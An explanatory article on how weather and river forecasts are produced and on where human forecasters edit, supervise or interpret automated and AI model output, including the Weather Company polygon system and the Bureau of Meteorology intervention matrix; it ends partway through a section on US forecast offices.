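# Human roles in automated weather and flood forecasting

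## How an operational forecast is made and where people act in it

National weather services, river forecast centres and private companies produce most routine weather and flood forecasts. A forecast is operational when such a body issues it on a schedule for real use, rather than as a research run or a test on past dates. Computers now do most of the work, but people still choose between computer forecasts, correct some of them, decide whether to warn, and explain the result to those who have to act on it. People in the profession disagree about how much of this people should keep doing, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the steps in making a forecast.

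The division of labour between forecasters and computers has shifted several times. Forecasters once plotted observations on a chart, drew the weather map by hand and judged from it what would come next. Numerical weather prediction (NWP), which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer, then took over the prediction step. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, began producing such forecasts in 1965, according to its *AI in weather science*. In 1972 two American scientists, Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry, published a statistical method for turning raw computer output into forecasts for particular places. By 1977 another American, Leonard Snellman, was warning that forecasters who relied on such output would lose their own skill. In the 2000s American forecasters moved from writing text to editing grids, which are maps made of numbers, and Australia's Bureau of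 Meteorology later did the same. Most recently, weather services have begun using AI models, which learn from past data how the atmosphere evolves instead of solving the equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to national services, put one into operation in 2025. Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), did so on 2 March 2026.

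### From observation to guidance

On a Tuesday in autumn, a weather service might issue a forecast of Wednesday's maximum temperature in a valley town. The forecast's lead time, the interval between its issue and the moment it describes, is about a day.

A forecast starts with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026) reports that around 800 million observations arrive each day, and that about 60 million quality-controlled ones become available to the forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments. Software screens the observations because there are too many for people to check by eye. A forecaster can still lay a satellite image over the model's starting state and look for places where the two disagree. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield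 and colleagues, 2022) lists this check among the things people contribute at this stage.

A forecast model needs a value at every point of its grid, but observations leave gaps. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining new observations with a short-range forecast from the previous run. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The computer produces the analysis without anyone adjusting it. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to skip this step with an AI system, now running in real time, that forecasts directly from observations.

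The next step is the model run. An NWP model steps the equations forward from the analysis. An AI model also moves forward in steps, but without the equations. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes DWD's model of that name, which takes the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago and produces the state three hours ahead. It then takes its own output as input and repeats, so a 180-hour forecast needs 60 steps. AICON still depends on DWD's conventional model, ICON. It learned from a long reconstruction of past weather made with ICON, and it starts each forecast from ICON's analysis.

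Over a year of comparisons with observations, AICON did better than ICON on most surface variables in the first few days and worse on surface pressure beyond about day two. Its fields are also too smooth, because training on squared error penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place more than a vague one. This makes its forecasts of extremes worse. AICON's early tracks for Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026 were better than ICON's, but it made the storm far too weak. AI models can still forecast some extremes. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the conventional model did. This is a single case study, which the paper presents alongside its general scores.

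People monitor and evaluate the model run but do not change its numbers. At DWD, operators watch the system day and night. Before DWD approved AICON, its forecasters spent months comparing the output with that of other models almost every day. They judged it about as good as ICON over Germany and useful in practice, with a tendency to underpredict strong winds. Knowing such errors helps forecasters interpret the output after the run. For example, at lead times beyond about three days, AICON produces unrealistically heavy rain at the same isolated points along coastlines, and a forecaster who has seen this before can discount it.

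A single model run doesn't show how uncertain its forecast is. Forecasting centres therefore also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points or models. If 20 of 50 forecasts predict fog in a valley on Wednesday morning, the raw probability of fog is 40%. Stuart and colleagues point out that most ensembles need calibration before such probabilities are reliable. With calibrated forecasts, fog should occur on about 40% of the days given a 40% probability, measured over many such days.

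The last automatic step is post-processing, the statistical correction or blending of raw model output against past observations. A model with grid cells 13 km wide averages the valley together with the hills around it, and so gets the town wrong in much the same way day after day. A regression equation can learn the pattern:

town maximum = a + b × (model temperature) + c × (model humidity) + …

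The coefficients come from past pairs of forecasts and observations. If a model is too new to have past forecasts, its developers produce hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with the current system. Services also combine several models into a consensus forecast, such as the US National Blend of Models, by averaging or weighting them. Suppose the raw model predicts 15.5°C for Wednesday and post-processing lowers this to 14°C. The 14°C figure is guidance, the automated output that a forecaster receives before the official forecast goes out.

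### Editing, warning and explaining

The official forecast is the one the responsible body issues under its own name, with or without human changes. In the US National Weather Service, the forecaster opens a program called the Graphical Forecast Editor, picks a model or blend to fill the grid, and alters the values with "smart tools", small routines that apply a rule across an area. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* gives an example that fits the valley town. If fog forms overnight, the morning sun's energy may go into clearing the fog instead of warming the air, and the day stays cooler. A forecaster who expects thicker fog than the guidance predicts might lower the maximum from 14 to 12. Such a change is called an intervention, or edit.

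Other organisations arrange the editing differently. The Met Office says that its Expert Weather Hub, a central team of senior meteorologists, advises on key updates to model output. Stuart and colleagues describe a system at The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, in which forecasters draw polygons on a map and attach instructions to them. The computer applies an instruction only when a user requests a forecast for a place inside the polygon. Everywhere else, the automated forecast goes out unedited. Stuart and colleagues expect that as guidance improves, hand-editing in the National Weather Service and the US Air Force will be limited to high-impact events. They also ask whether editing an automated forecast still counts as forecasting.

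Warnings come next. The machine output at this stage tends to be a probability, and a person decides whether it justifies a warning and for which hazard. The American tool ProbSevere, for example, attaches hazard probabilities to individual storms using radar, satellite and model data. For a thunderstorm near Albany, New York, on 7 October 2020, it gave probabilities of 4% for severe hail, 65% for severe wind and 34% for a tornado. Ramsdale's *Towards a Future Forecast Process* describes research that would also automate part of the search for hazards. It uses an archive of issued warnings to train a system to highlight likely hazards, so that meteorologists can spend their time on those.

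The next step is to put the forecast into words. Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* that human meteorologists draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 text products, although the service has been testing AI drafting on the Shipping Forecast. For snow, forecasters in American offices choose the most likely depth, and software then calculates a low and a high figure (the 10th and 90th percentiles) for the briefing to road crews and schools.

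The final stage is verification, which compares the forecast with what happened. People choose which score the computers calculate, and that choice matters a good deal.

### The river forecast

A river forecast goes through the same stages as a weather forecast, but people do more of the work manually. Pagano, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges of Operational River Forecasting*, drew on the lead author's 16 months of visits to forecasters in 24 countries. They found that meteorologists assimilate tens of millions of observations a day automatically, while the typical river forecaster handles hundreds per forecast cycle manually. Ultrasonic gauges on busy waterways often record the height of a passing barge instead of the water, and a crude automatic filter may delete readings from a real flash flood because they look like a faulty spike.

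The hydrologist runs the model twice. The first run uses observed weather up to the present to estimate how wet the soil is and how much snow lies in the hills. Soil wetness matters because the same rain produces a very different flood on dry ground than on saturated ground. The second run starts from those conditions and uses forecast rainfall and temperature to predict the river's flow. Errors in the rainfall forecast carry over into the river forecast, so a flood warning can prove false if the storm hits the next valley instead. Below a dam, the flow also depends on how much water the operator decides to release. The river downstream can be highly predictable if the forecaster knows the release plan, but better modelling of the physics won't help much without it.

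Countries differ in where they let the forecaster intervene. In the United States, at the time of those visits, hydrologists changed the model's internal states by hand, such as by adding soil moisture until the simulated river matched the gauge. Newer European systems corrected the states automatically and had the forecaster adjust the inputs or outputs. Pagano and colleagues call the first kind of forecaster a model controller and the second a model overseer. A controller can more easily contribute to the simulation, but an overseer's system works better with ensembles and statistical post-processing. This is probably because those methods need a long, consistent record of past forecasts, and nobody can re-create the changes a hydrologist would have made by hand in the past.

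*Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes manual, "forecasters-in-the-loop" work as still the prevailing practice in flood forecasting. It holds that experts need to check the output of deep learning models before it is used, even where these models predict better than conventional ones. It also notes the drawback that competent forecasters take years to train and their expertise is hard to pass on.

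### Names for the roles

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must act on each forecast before it goes out | A hydrologist who corrects the model's soil moisture before every forecast |
| Over the loop | Supervises forecasts that go out automatically, and changes some of them | A Weather Channel forecaster drawing a polygon |
| Out of the loop | Neither checks nor changes the forecast before it goes out | A fully automatic phone forecast with no one on watch |
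| Designer | Builds, calibrates, tests and maintains the system, and leaves individual forecasts alone | The DWD staff who built AICON |
| Interpreter | Explains what a forecast means for a user's decision, without necessarily changing its numbers | A meteorologist briefing air traffic controllers |

The literature defines "over the loop" more loosely than this. UCAR's *The OverTheLoop Streamflow Forecast Demonstration Project*, which describes an American trial of hands-off river forecasting, says that weather forecasting went over the loop three decades ago, when forecasters began interpreting the output of automated models instead of analysing maps by hand. Under the stricter definition, a forecaster who has to approve every grid before release is still in the loop, however good the model is. Designers also do more than write models. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*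 (2026) expects machine learning to change how services handle observations, manage computing and verify their systems, and people have to set up and maintain all of this.

One person can hold several of these roles in a shift. Pagano and colleagues show a forecaster at Électricité de France, the French power company, on the phone to a dam manager about floods expected on the Drac River, with an ensemble of river flows on the screen. A hydrologist in that job might start the morning over the loop, watching automatic runs come in. If the dam manager mentions a release that the model does not include, the hydrologist is now in the loop, because the forecast for the stretch below the dam cannot go out until the hydrologist corrects it. Telling the manager what the ensemble implies for the gates is interpretation, and recalibrating the model that afternoon for the next flood is design.

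### Measuring what the person adds

The obvious test of an edit is whether it brought the forecast closer to the truth. Added value puts a number on it:

added value = 1 − (error of official forecast ÷ error of guidance)

If the guidance for the valley town has an average error of 2.5 degrees in maximum temperature and the official forecast has an average error of 2.4, the added value is 1 − 2.4/2.5, or 4%. A value of zero means the forecaster changed nothing or the good and bad edits cancelled out. If the official error were 2.6, the added value would be −4%, meaning the raw guidance was more accurate.

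Added value is closely related to what meteorologists call skill. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually one that is easy to beat, such as the long-term average or "same as today". Added value uses the guidance as the reference, which is much harder to beat. The idea goes back to at least 1972, when *How "Good" is a Forecast?* listed the forecasts of "another echelon" among the usual standards of comparison.

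Both the choice of guidance and the use of averages can distort the figure. If the forecaster's error of 2.4 degrees were compared with a raw model's error of 3.0, the added value would be 20%, but most of that would come from post-processing. If the forecaster edits only one day in ten, and on those days cuts the error from 4.0 degrees to 3.0, the added value is 25% on the days that needed attention but the same 4% as before over all days. CAWCR warns more generally that pooling all cases can bias a result towards the most common weather, such as days when nothing severe happens.

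Mean error also does not suit yes-or-no forecasts, which include most warnings. CAWCR gives the example of an invented year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 dry days correctly forecast. The forecasts were right on 83% of days, but forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right on 71%. Two other measures are more informative. The forecasts caught 78% of the rainy days, and 32% of the rain forecasts were false alarms. A forecaster can usually catch more rainy days by forecasting rain more often, but a larger share of those forecasts will then be false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on who uses them.

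In *What is a good forecast?*, the American meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, so a forecaster who expects 12 degrees but issues 14 to agree with the office next door is being inconsistent. Quality is the match between forecast and observation. Value is the benefit that users get from making decisions with the forecast. Murphy held that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". Palmer and Richardson (2014) start from this line in *Decisions, decisions…!* and write that the sole purpose of a weather forecast is to help someone decide, whether about carrying an umbrella or evacuating a coastal city.

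A forecast's value can be higher or lower than its quality suggests. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. A model forecast that puts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns would do badly on most standard scores, but would still be useful to a forecaster writing the public forecast. At an airport, where unexpected fog is very costly, forecasting fog too often can be the right policy even though it worsens the error scores.

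Much the same holds for edits. Lowering Wednesday's maximum from 14 degrees to 12 may halve the error without changing anyone's plans, while a two-degree cut on a winter night, from 1 above freezing to 1 below, determines whether the council salts the roads. An interpreter can also add value without changing the forecast's quality, for example when a phone call about an unedited computer forecast helps a dam manager make a better decision, but the formula gives that call an added value of zero.

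## The case for forecasters who make and edit the forecast

Some of the best-known arguments for keeping human forecasters come from people who think most editing is a waste of time. Brooks, Fritsch and Doswell (1996), in *The Future of Weather Forecasting*, accepted that forecasters added little practical value to the guidance in most situations. They wanted to keep people to correct the forecast when the guidance is badly wrong and to forecast weather that threatens life and property. The case for river forecasters is broader, because hydrologists at American river forecast centres check and correct the forecast even on quiet days.

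### Rescuing the forecast on bad days

The numbers behind this view come from Brooks's personal essay *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*. In American temperature forecasts for 1993, the day-ahead guidance came within 5°F (about 3°C) of the observed temperature 85% of the time, and within 10°F over 98% of the time. An error under 5°F makes little difference to most people unless the temperature is near freezing. With one maximum and one minimum to forecast each day, that left perhaps 14 of the 730 forecasts a year in which a forecaster could make a big difference.

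Average scores can hide those 14 cases. Brooks imagines two forecasters with perfect knowledge of different things. Forecaster A leaves the guidance alone when it is exactly right and otherwise moves it 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B changes the guidance only when it is wrong by more than 10°F, and then issues exactly the right temperature. On the 1993 figures, A cuts the root-mean-square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) by 17.4%, and B cuts it by 11.1%. A scores better, but nobody would notice A's changes, while B removes the errors that lead people into bad decisions. No real forecaster has B's knowledge, though, so the example doesn't show that people do this in practice.

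Computer models work best when the atmosphere is behaving simply, so they fail on the hardest forecasts, and the forecaster then has to fall back on an understanding of the atmosphere. Brooks calls this a Catch-22. For example, cloud modelling suggests that an error of about 1°C in the temperature roughly three kilometres up is enough to make a thunderstorm forecast wrong. In 2022 Stuart and colleagues extended the argument to machine learning. An extreme event may have few or no precedents in a model's training data, so someone has to recognise that the output is unrealistic. They suggest showing forecasters which variables carry the most weight in a machine-learned forecast, so that they can see when today's values lie outside the range of the training data. DWD's AICON, which greatly underestimated the strength of Typhoon Sinlaku, made the sort of error they would want a person to catch.

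A rare event is rare for people too, though, and a forecaster in a small district may go years without practice. Brooks and colleagues dealt with this by working out how large an office's area should be. If the guidance for one town has a large error on 2% of days, and errors in different towns are independent, the chance of at least one large error among *n* towns on a given day is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This reaches 50% at about 35 towns, roughly a tenth of the places in the contiguous United States that had such guidance. Large errors tend to occur together, so the real number would be higher. They concluded that the country needed about ten forecast offices, while the National Weather Service was planning about a hundred, with around ten forecasters on duty in each.

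They compared such an office to a fire station, where the crew spends much of a shift training and doing support work so that enough skilled people are there in an emergency. A group is also less likely than a lone forecaster to become absorbed in a tornado threat and miss a flash flood. Under a "Top Gun" model, trainees would take a course, probably 12 to 18 months long, that many would fail. Those who passed would have their performance checked continuously and would lose their certification if their skill declined and retraining didn't help. The plan would have reduced the number of meteorologists in the service, so protecting jobs is an unlikely motive.

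Both jobs depend on recognising the days when the guidance is bad, a skill that Brooks admits comes first. A forecaster who tries to correct good guidance makes it worse.

### A river forecaster's shift

River forecasters can be useful even on ordinary days. The Colorado Basin River Forecast Center in Salt Lake City publishes the checklist that its hydrologists work through (CBRFC, 2026). The list for Thursday 2 April has dozens of tasks, and in many of them the hydrologists supply something that the river model lacks.

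After reading the overnight messages, the hydrologist collects figures on how much water people are storing or diverting upstream. Some arrive automatically, but several utilities and treatment plants email spreadsheets, which the hydrologist saves one by one after checking the spam folder. The hydrologist enters the flow for the Davis-Weber Canal by hand.

The model also needs current information about the shape of the riverbed. A gauge measures the height of the water, and a rating curve converts that height into a flow. When the river scours its bed or drops sediment on it, the old curve gives the wrong flow. So each day the hydrologist fetches new curves and corrections from the US Geological Survey and Colorado's water agency, and plots the affected sites to see whether the flows look right. The hydrologist then flags faulty sensors, looks for dams that are spilling, and checks for ice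 jams, which can raise the water at a gauge without more water coming down the river.

Rainfall takes more judgement. According to Glaudemans, Tilles and Lawrence of the National Weather Service, staff interactively correct hourly rainfall maps, which combine rain gauge, radar and satellite data, before using them for official river forecasts at more than 2,800 places. At CBRFC the hydrologist reviews the previous 48 hours of rain and compares the map with a separate radar product. According to the Arkansas-Red Basin River Forecast Center's *How NWS River Forecast Centers use CoCoRaHS Data*, volunteers who read their own gauges usually measure the most intense rain more accurately than automated instruments do, and more often than not report the largest totals in extreme events. The centre's staff also like to get reports of zero, because a gauge that someone reads every day is easier to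 trust.

Under the National Weather Service's *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021), each centre also receives rainfall forecasts from national and local offices, adjusts them if necessary, and decides how many hours of forecast rain to put into the river model. The centre should include more hours if moderate flooding or worse looks likely, partly because the public may assume that a river forecast already accounts for an approaching storm when the storm is expected after those hours end.

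With the inputs ready, the hydrologist runs the model and compares simulated with observed flow. The California Nevada River Forecast Center's *Flood Forecasting* describes how its forecasters review the model's performance over the past several days or weeks, adjust it at each forecast point, and project the river three to five days ahead. The hard part is working out why simulated and observed flow differ. Suppose the model simulates 100 cubic metres per second at a gauge that shows 80. If the soil upstream is drier than the model has it, the hydrologist should lower the model's soil moisture, which also lowers the forecast flow over the following days. If a reservoir is holding back the missing 20, the soil moisture needs no correction, and the river will rise again when the operator opens the gates. If the rating curve is out of date, the river may be carrying 100, in which case the model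 needs no change. The mismatch looks the same in all three cases, and the wrong correction makes the forecast worse. The National Weather Service therefore requires its river forecasters to recognise when conditions fall outside the model's assumptions and to know how to modify a run in response.

Reservoir releases are the clearest case of knowledge held outside the system. A model can't get the release plan from gauge data, because the operator may not have decided on one when the run starts. The French forecaster on the Drac got this information by telephoning the dam manager. The California Nevada River Forecast Center sends reservoir operators a three-day inflow forecast, which it updates at least every six hours in heavy runoff. The operators use the forecast to plan their releases, then report those plans back so that the hydrologist can add them to the forecast downstream. By 2009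 the centre had moved into the same premises as the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the area's largest reservoirs, and the centre's staff reported that this had greatly improved coordination.

The hydrologist then reruns the model and saves the corrected states. At CBRFC this has to happen before the daily ensemble run, so that a manual correction to the modelled snow or soil carries into the whole ensemble. The hydrologist issues the forecast, checks that it has reached the national system, and reviews the ensemble results before approving them. The checklist has columns for runs at 06:30, 11:00 and 2:00, and another for extra runs. National Weather Service rules also call for a new forecast whenever the current one no longer matches conditions on the river. Centres normally have staff on duty for 16 hours a day, and extend this up to 24 when moderate flooding begins or is expected.

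Saving spreadsheets clearly doesn't need a person. Data for the Elkhead and Wolford reservoirs already reach the Colorado centre automatically from the web, and doing the same for the others would take only effort and agreement. Diagnosing a mismatch is harder to automate, and some causes never appear in any data feed. Pagano and colleagues show a channel in Giza, Egypt, where floating barrels normally hold back the rubbish. In a flood the rubbish blocks the bridges, and the water backs up into nearby neighbourhoods. A forecaster who has seen the channel can allow for that. But Pagano and colleagues also report that American forecasters' dependence on manual corrections has held back the development of automatic ones, so some of the work remains manual because it has always been done that way.

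### Learning the weather by forecasting it

Another argument is that people who diagnose the atmosphere every day build a mental picture of how weather systems develop, which they draw on when the guidance is wrong or the models disagree. Stuart and colleagues list two American meteorologists, Lance Bosart and Charles Doswell, among those who have argued against replacing people. They cite Bosart's 2003 article for the point that forecasters who recognise large-scale weather patterns can find errors at every stage of the automated process. They cite Doswell, who wrote in 2004 about forecasters' rules of thumb and co-wrote the 1996 plan, for the benefit of being able to correct them. They suggest that someone with this knowledge could judge which group of forecasts in an ensemble is the most likely. Bosart and Paul Roebber had also warned in 1996 that forecasters' skills would waste away without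 regular use.

Stuart, Market and colleagues, in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (2006), distinguished experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in diagnosing and predicting the weather. Forecasters who study past events get better, while those who mostly follow the model and keep up with the latest software procedures don't. Stuart and colleagues also looked forward to forecasters changing a model's settings and rerunning it to explore cause and effect in the atmosphere, which would teach them more than overwriting its output.

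The same article contains the best evidence against treating editing as a form of learning. Forecasters in the National Weather Service and elsewhere reported that producing graphics and text could take up more of their work than analysing the weather. If so, the argument supports giving forecasters time for analysis, which hand-editing grids may use up. There was also little research to settle the matter when the debate began, and in 1996 Brooks and colleagues knew of no study documenting how people make weather forecasts.

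### Who reached the consensus

The 2006 article came out of a two-day forum at the American Meteorological Society's annual meeting in Seattle in January 2004. Up to 200 people attended, in eight randomly assembled groups that discussed different issues. They broadly agreed that model output is guidance and not truth, and many were uncomfortable with a fully automated process. They could not agree on the lead times at which the guidance was most valuable. Under one proposal, the future forecaster would work like an airline pilot, who lets the aircraft fly itself and takes over at critical moments. Stuart and colleagues also thought forecasters would probably become communicators or interpreters.

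The 2022 article updated this exercise. A team of 18 meteorologists and one cognitive-systems engineer, who studies how people work with machines, ran four webinars, each with 60 to 80 connections, and then four panel discussions on 15 January 2020, before audiences of about 40 to 80. They also took comments by email and in person. Stuart and colleagues described one possible future, some decades away, in which people would largely be confined to developing algorithms, verifying forecasts and dealing with the organisations that use them. They instead favoured what they called their consensus view, in which people stay more involved, "particularly for communication and decision support".

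That consensus is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Every webinar presenter and panellist was one of the article's 19 authors, and the lead author, a National Weather Service meteorologist, moderated all eight sessions. The other authors included Air Force and AccuWeather meteorologists and university staff who teach future forecasters. Two authors, Robert Hoffman and Paul Roebber, had also co-written *Minding the Weather* (2023, first published in 2017), which its publisher summarises as "Human expertise will always be necessary." The authors know the work better than almost anyone, but they also have careers, courses or products that depend on it. However, Brooks, an author of both articles, had written in his personal essay that he saw a significant probability that people would be out of the forecasting loop within 20 years, except for presentation.

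They reject the more automated future mainly on the grounds that no computer system is fully self-sufficient. When a system's picture of the world is wrong, they write, "it is the humans who jump in to fix things". That is a good reason to have capable people available but a weaker one to have them edit every forecast, and the consensus emphasizes communication more than editing.

### Time and scale

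The main practical objection is that people are slow. At a spacing of 2.5 km, the contiguous United States has about 1.3 million grid squares, so an hourly temperature forecast for the next week contains more than 200 million numbers. Smart tools let forecasters edit many of these at once, but forecasters still need time to think. If new guidance arrives every hour and a forecaster needs an hour to study and adjust it, the edited forecast is based on old guidance by the time it goes out. In 1996, Brooks and colleagues expected models to produce forecasts every few kilometres and every few minutes within a decade. They thought people would be unable to improve these forecasts at a meaningful number of places and times, except for users with very specific needs or when the model was grossly wrong.

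Faster updates also strain the remaining forecasters. Stuart and colleagues describe an experiment that measured forecasters' mental workload while using rapidly updating radar. In follow-up discussions, the forecasters suggested easing overload by having algorithms track trends in the radar signatures and by dividing office duties differently. Both remedies help, but the first gives the computer more of the work.

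River forecasts are easier to manage. The California Nevada River Forecast Center issued flood forecasts for about 80 places and split the work into eight areas of roughly ten places each, so that several forecasters could work at once. It forecast most places only when the river was above a set level or likely to exceed it. A hydrologist can give ten places individual attention, at least on rivers that take hours or days to rise. The same method would not work if the centre had to forecast every stream in California.

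Weather forecasters have mostly answered the objection by choosing where to intervene. *From Short Fuse Warnings to Long Range Forecasts* (Roys, 2019) describes how AccuWeather, a private American forecasting company, has its meteorologists focus on high-impact weather, where they can add most to the model's skill. Roys works for the company and gives no figures for this improvement. AccuWeather calls the process "human in the loop", but if its forecasters choose which events need them and let the other forecasts go out unchanged, they are working over the loop.

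## The case for supervising automated forecasts and intervening by exception

In July 2014 The Weather Company, the American firm behind The Weather Channel's forecasts, stopped holding its forecasts back for human editing. Rose, Eck and colleagues report in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that the old process added at least two hours between the computer guidance and the published forecast. The company considered automating everything, but its scientists argued for keeping forecasters because they believed forecasters still improved the first 60 hours or so of the forecast, especially for precipitation and unusual weather. As a compromise, forecasters could still change the forecast but could no longer delay it.

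People who favour supervising automated forecasts and intervening by exception generally accept that a good forecaster can improve some forecasts. They think it's a mistake to delay or rework all the others to improve those few. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology came to a similar view for a different reason. It doubted that editing grids improved accuracy enough to justify the hours its forecasters spent on it.

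### Rules applied on request

By 2020 The Weather Company's models were updating at least hourly, and users could ask for a forecast at more than 2 billion locations. Lidrbauch (2020), in *Humans over the Forecast Loop at The Weather Company, an IBM Business*, says that letting human input block publication is impractical at that scale. The company therefore stores the polygons its forecasters draw in a separate place from the forecast. Each polygon has a rule and the hours when that rule is valid. When someone opens the app, the computer applies any valid rules for the requested location to the latest automated forecast.

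Some of these rules, called filters, change the numbers. Others add a phrase such as "scattered frost", or a short message the forecaster has written for people in the area. Senior forecasters can also change each model's weight in the blend, but the change only takes effect the next time the computer blends the models.

Rose and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented forecaster, Marco, working a shift in late October. Marco expects cloud to keep temperatures around the Great Lakes near freezing overnight and suspects that the guidance will be too cold. He draws a polygon with a rule that changes the temperature to 32°F wherever it is below 31°F and cloud cover is at least 75%.

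Suppose the guidance for one town is 28°F with 90% cloud. Under Marco's rule, users see 32°F. If the next model run has 33°F, or clear skies and 25°F, the rule no longer applies and users see the model's temperature. The rule stays in place through model updates, but because Marco wrote it in terms of the weather, it stops applying when the guidance changes enough.

Other rules can become wrong when the forecast changes. Marco also limits overnight snowfall in one band to between 2 and 4 inches (5 to 10 cm), and the computer applies this limit by scaling the forecast precipitation up or down. If a later run correctly raised the total to 8 inches, users would keep seeing 4 until a forecaster removed the rule or it expired. The short-range forecast is moving thunderstorms over Arkansas too far north, so Marco raises the chance of rain by about 20 percentage points along their likely path. If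 the next run put the storms in the right place, the rule would add 20 points unnecessarily. Marco sets the thunderstorm rules to expire after only a few hours, in case nobody has time to come back to them. At the end of the shift he thinks the snowfall totals are too high, and he leaves them for the evening forecasters to fix.

In June 2015 the company asked forecasters in its Atlanta office about their first year with the system. It had saved them a lot of time. One forecaster used to spend up to two hours finishing the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country, and now spent about 30 minutes. Several had come to trust the automated forecast in routine weather. One found it hard to accept that the old edits had helped less than they had seemed to.

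The forecasters' main complaint was that they couldn't see what they were supervising. Users could get a new forecast almost as soon as the system had processed a model run, but the forecasters' own maps took another 20 to 30 minutes, and sometimes over an hour. Until then they had to click on one place after another to look for mistakes, which one described as "flying blind". In thundery weather the forecast chance of rain at a single place could go from 80% to 20% to 60% as new runs arrived, and a forecaster might not find out until after the public had seen it. The two-hour wait had at least given someone a chance to catch a bad forecast first. Some also complained that the company discouraged or even forbade corrections that made its weather maps look ragged, including ones they thought made the forecast much better.

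The polygons' effect on accuracy is unclear. Temperature and precipitation forecasts were better than a year earlier, but Rose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a new automated system that the company introduced as part of the same change.

### The Bureau of Meteorology's matrix

From 2008, the Bureau's forecasters edited seven days of grids in each of seven regions, which largely followed state borders. In bad cases, forecast rain or fog ended abruptly at a state line. *The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020) reports another problem with the software. It generated the written forecast from the grids, so forecasters sometimes made a grid worse by changing its numbers just to get the right words.

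In 2019 the Bureau introduced the Optimised Forecast Process for forecasts three or more days ahead. Forecasters went on using their own judgement for shorter lead times. For the longer ones, they now start by loading an automated first draft called FirstCut, which comes mostly from the Bureau's consensus forecast. Software then makes standard adjustments, such as strengthening the wind around alpine terrain, and adds descriptions such as "patchy frost".

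The forecaster then decides whether to change the draft by making two ratings. Probability is how confident the forecaster is in the expected weather. Value is how much a change would matter to the people who use the forecast, in terms of the community's safety and prosperity. A matrix turns each pair of ratings into one of three results. "No intervention" means that a change would have no effect on the forecast or warning service, "intervention recommended" that the effect would be demonstrable, and "intervention required" that it would be critical. Sturrock and Griffiths give examples:

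| Situation | Probability | Value of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain event six days ahead | Unlikely | Anything below Extremely High | No intervention |
| Possible tropical cyclone six days ahead | Unlikely | Extremely High | Intervention recommended |
| Thunderstorms over active fires, three to four days ahead | Likely | High to Very High | Intervention recommended or required |
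| The same thunderstorms with no fires or drought | Likely | Low to Moderate | No intervention |

A forecaster who edits the grid to show one scenario for an uncertain event six days ahead will probably make the forecast worse, because any single scenario is unlikely to come true. A possible cyclone is no easier to predict, but it is important enough that the Bureau wants its maps and text to match what it is telling people about the danger.

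On 8 October 2019, fires were burning in northeast New South Wales and southeast Queensland after three very dry and warm years. The models forecast 10 to 20 mm of rain there for 11 and 12 October, which a fire service could easily have read as widespread rain that would dampen the fires. The forecasters instead expected thunderstorms, with less than 1 mm in some places and well over 20 mm in others. Gusts from the storms could make the fires behave erratically, and lightning could start new ones. The forecasters were mostly happy with the forecast chance of rain, so they concentrated on where the forecast showed thunderstorms and how it described them. Storms were widespread over the two days, bringing around 10 mm to many places and up to 50 mm to a few.

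If the same storms had been heading for land without fires or drought, the forecasters would have left the draft alone, because its vagueness about thunderstorms would have done less harm. The process is therefore meant to improve what Murphy called value more than quality. The October edits would hardly have changed a score based on rainfall error, even if they stopped a fire crew from counting on rain.

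The matrix still leaves a lot to judgement, because the forecaster supplies both ratings. The October case is also a single example, which two of the Bureau's own staff chose to illustrate the process. Although the Bureau has reduced the editing, its forecasters are still in the loop under the strict definition, because one of them has to load the draft, go through the rules and publish the result.

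Forecasters also record when they intervene and why. The Bureau wants to use these records to improve its procedures and guidance, according to *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley 2020). Recording the reason for an edit is useful because similar edits can need different remedies. If forecasters keep adding frost to the same valleys because the guidance misses it, developers can correct the guidance. If they keep rewording thunderstorm forecasts for fire crews, the crews may need a new product. Sturrock and Griffiths expected edits like those of October 2019 to become less necessary once the Bureau had better guidance on the probability of thunderstorms. Without a record, forecasters can keep fixing the same fault by hand for years, as American river forecasters have done.

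Improving an automated system can make a whole class of edits unnecessary. In August 2024 the Bureau moved its rainfall forecasts to a new system that uses machine learning to calibrate them. *Towards a sustainable workflow for post-processing development and evaluation* (Owen, Abellan and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasters no longer had to make routine corrections to the rainfall guidance, which saved them significant time. However, users found shortcomings in the forecasts of rare, very heavy rain. This fits the case for intervening by exception, as long as someone notices when a forecast needs correcting.

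### A common starting point in the United States

American forecasters had more freedom than Australian ones, and their forecasts were less consistent. Each of the National Weather Service's 122 forecast offices could build its own editing tools and choose its own models, and the resulting forecasts often didn't match where two offices' areas met. According to a UCAR training module, forecasters sometimes spent up to four hours refining their grids.

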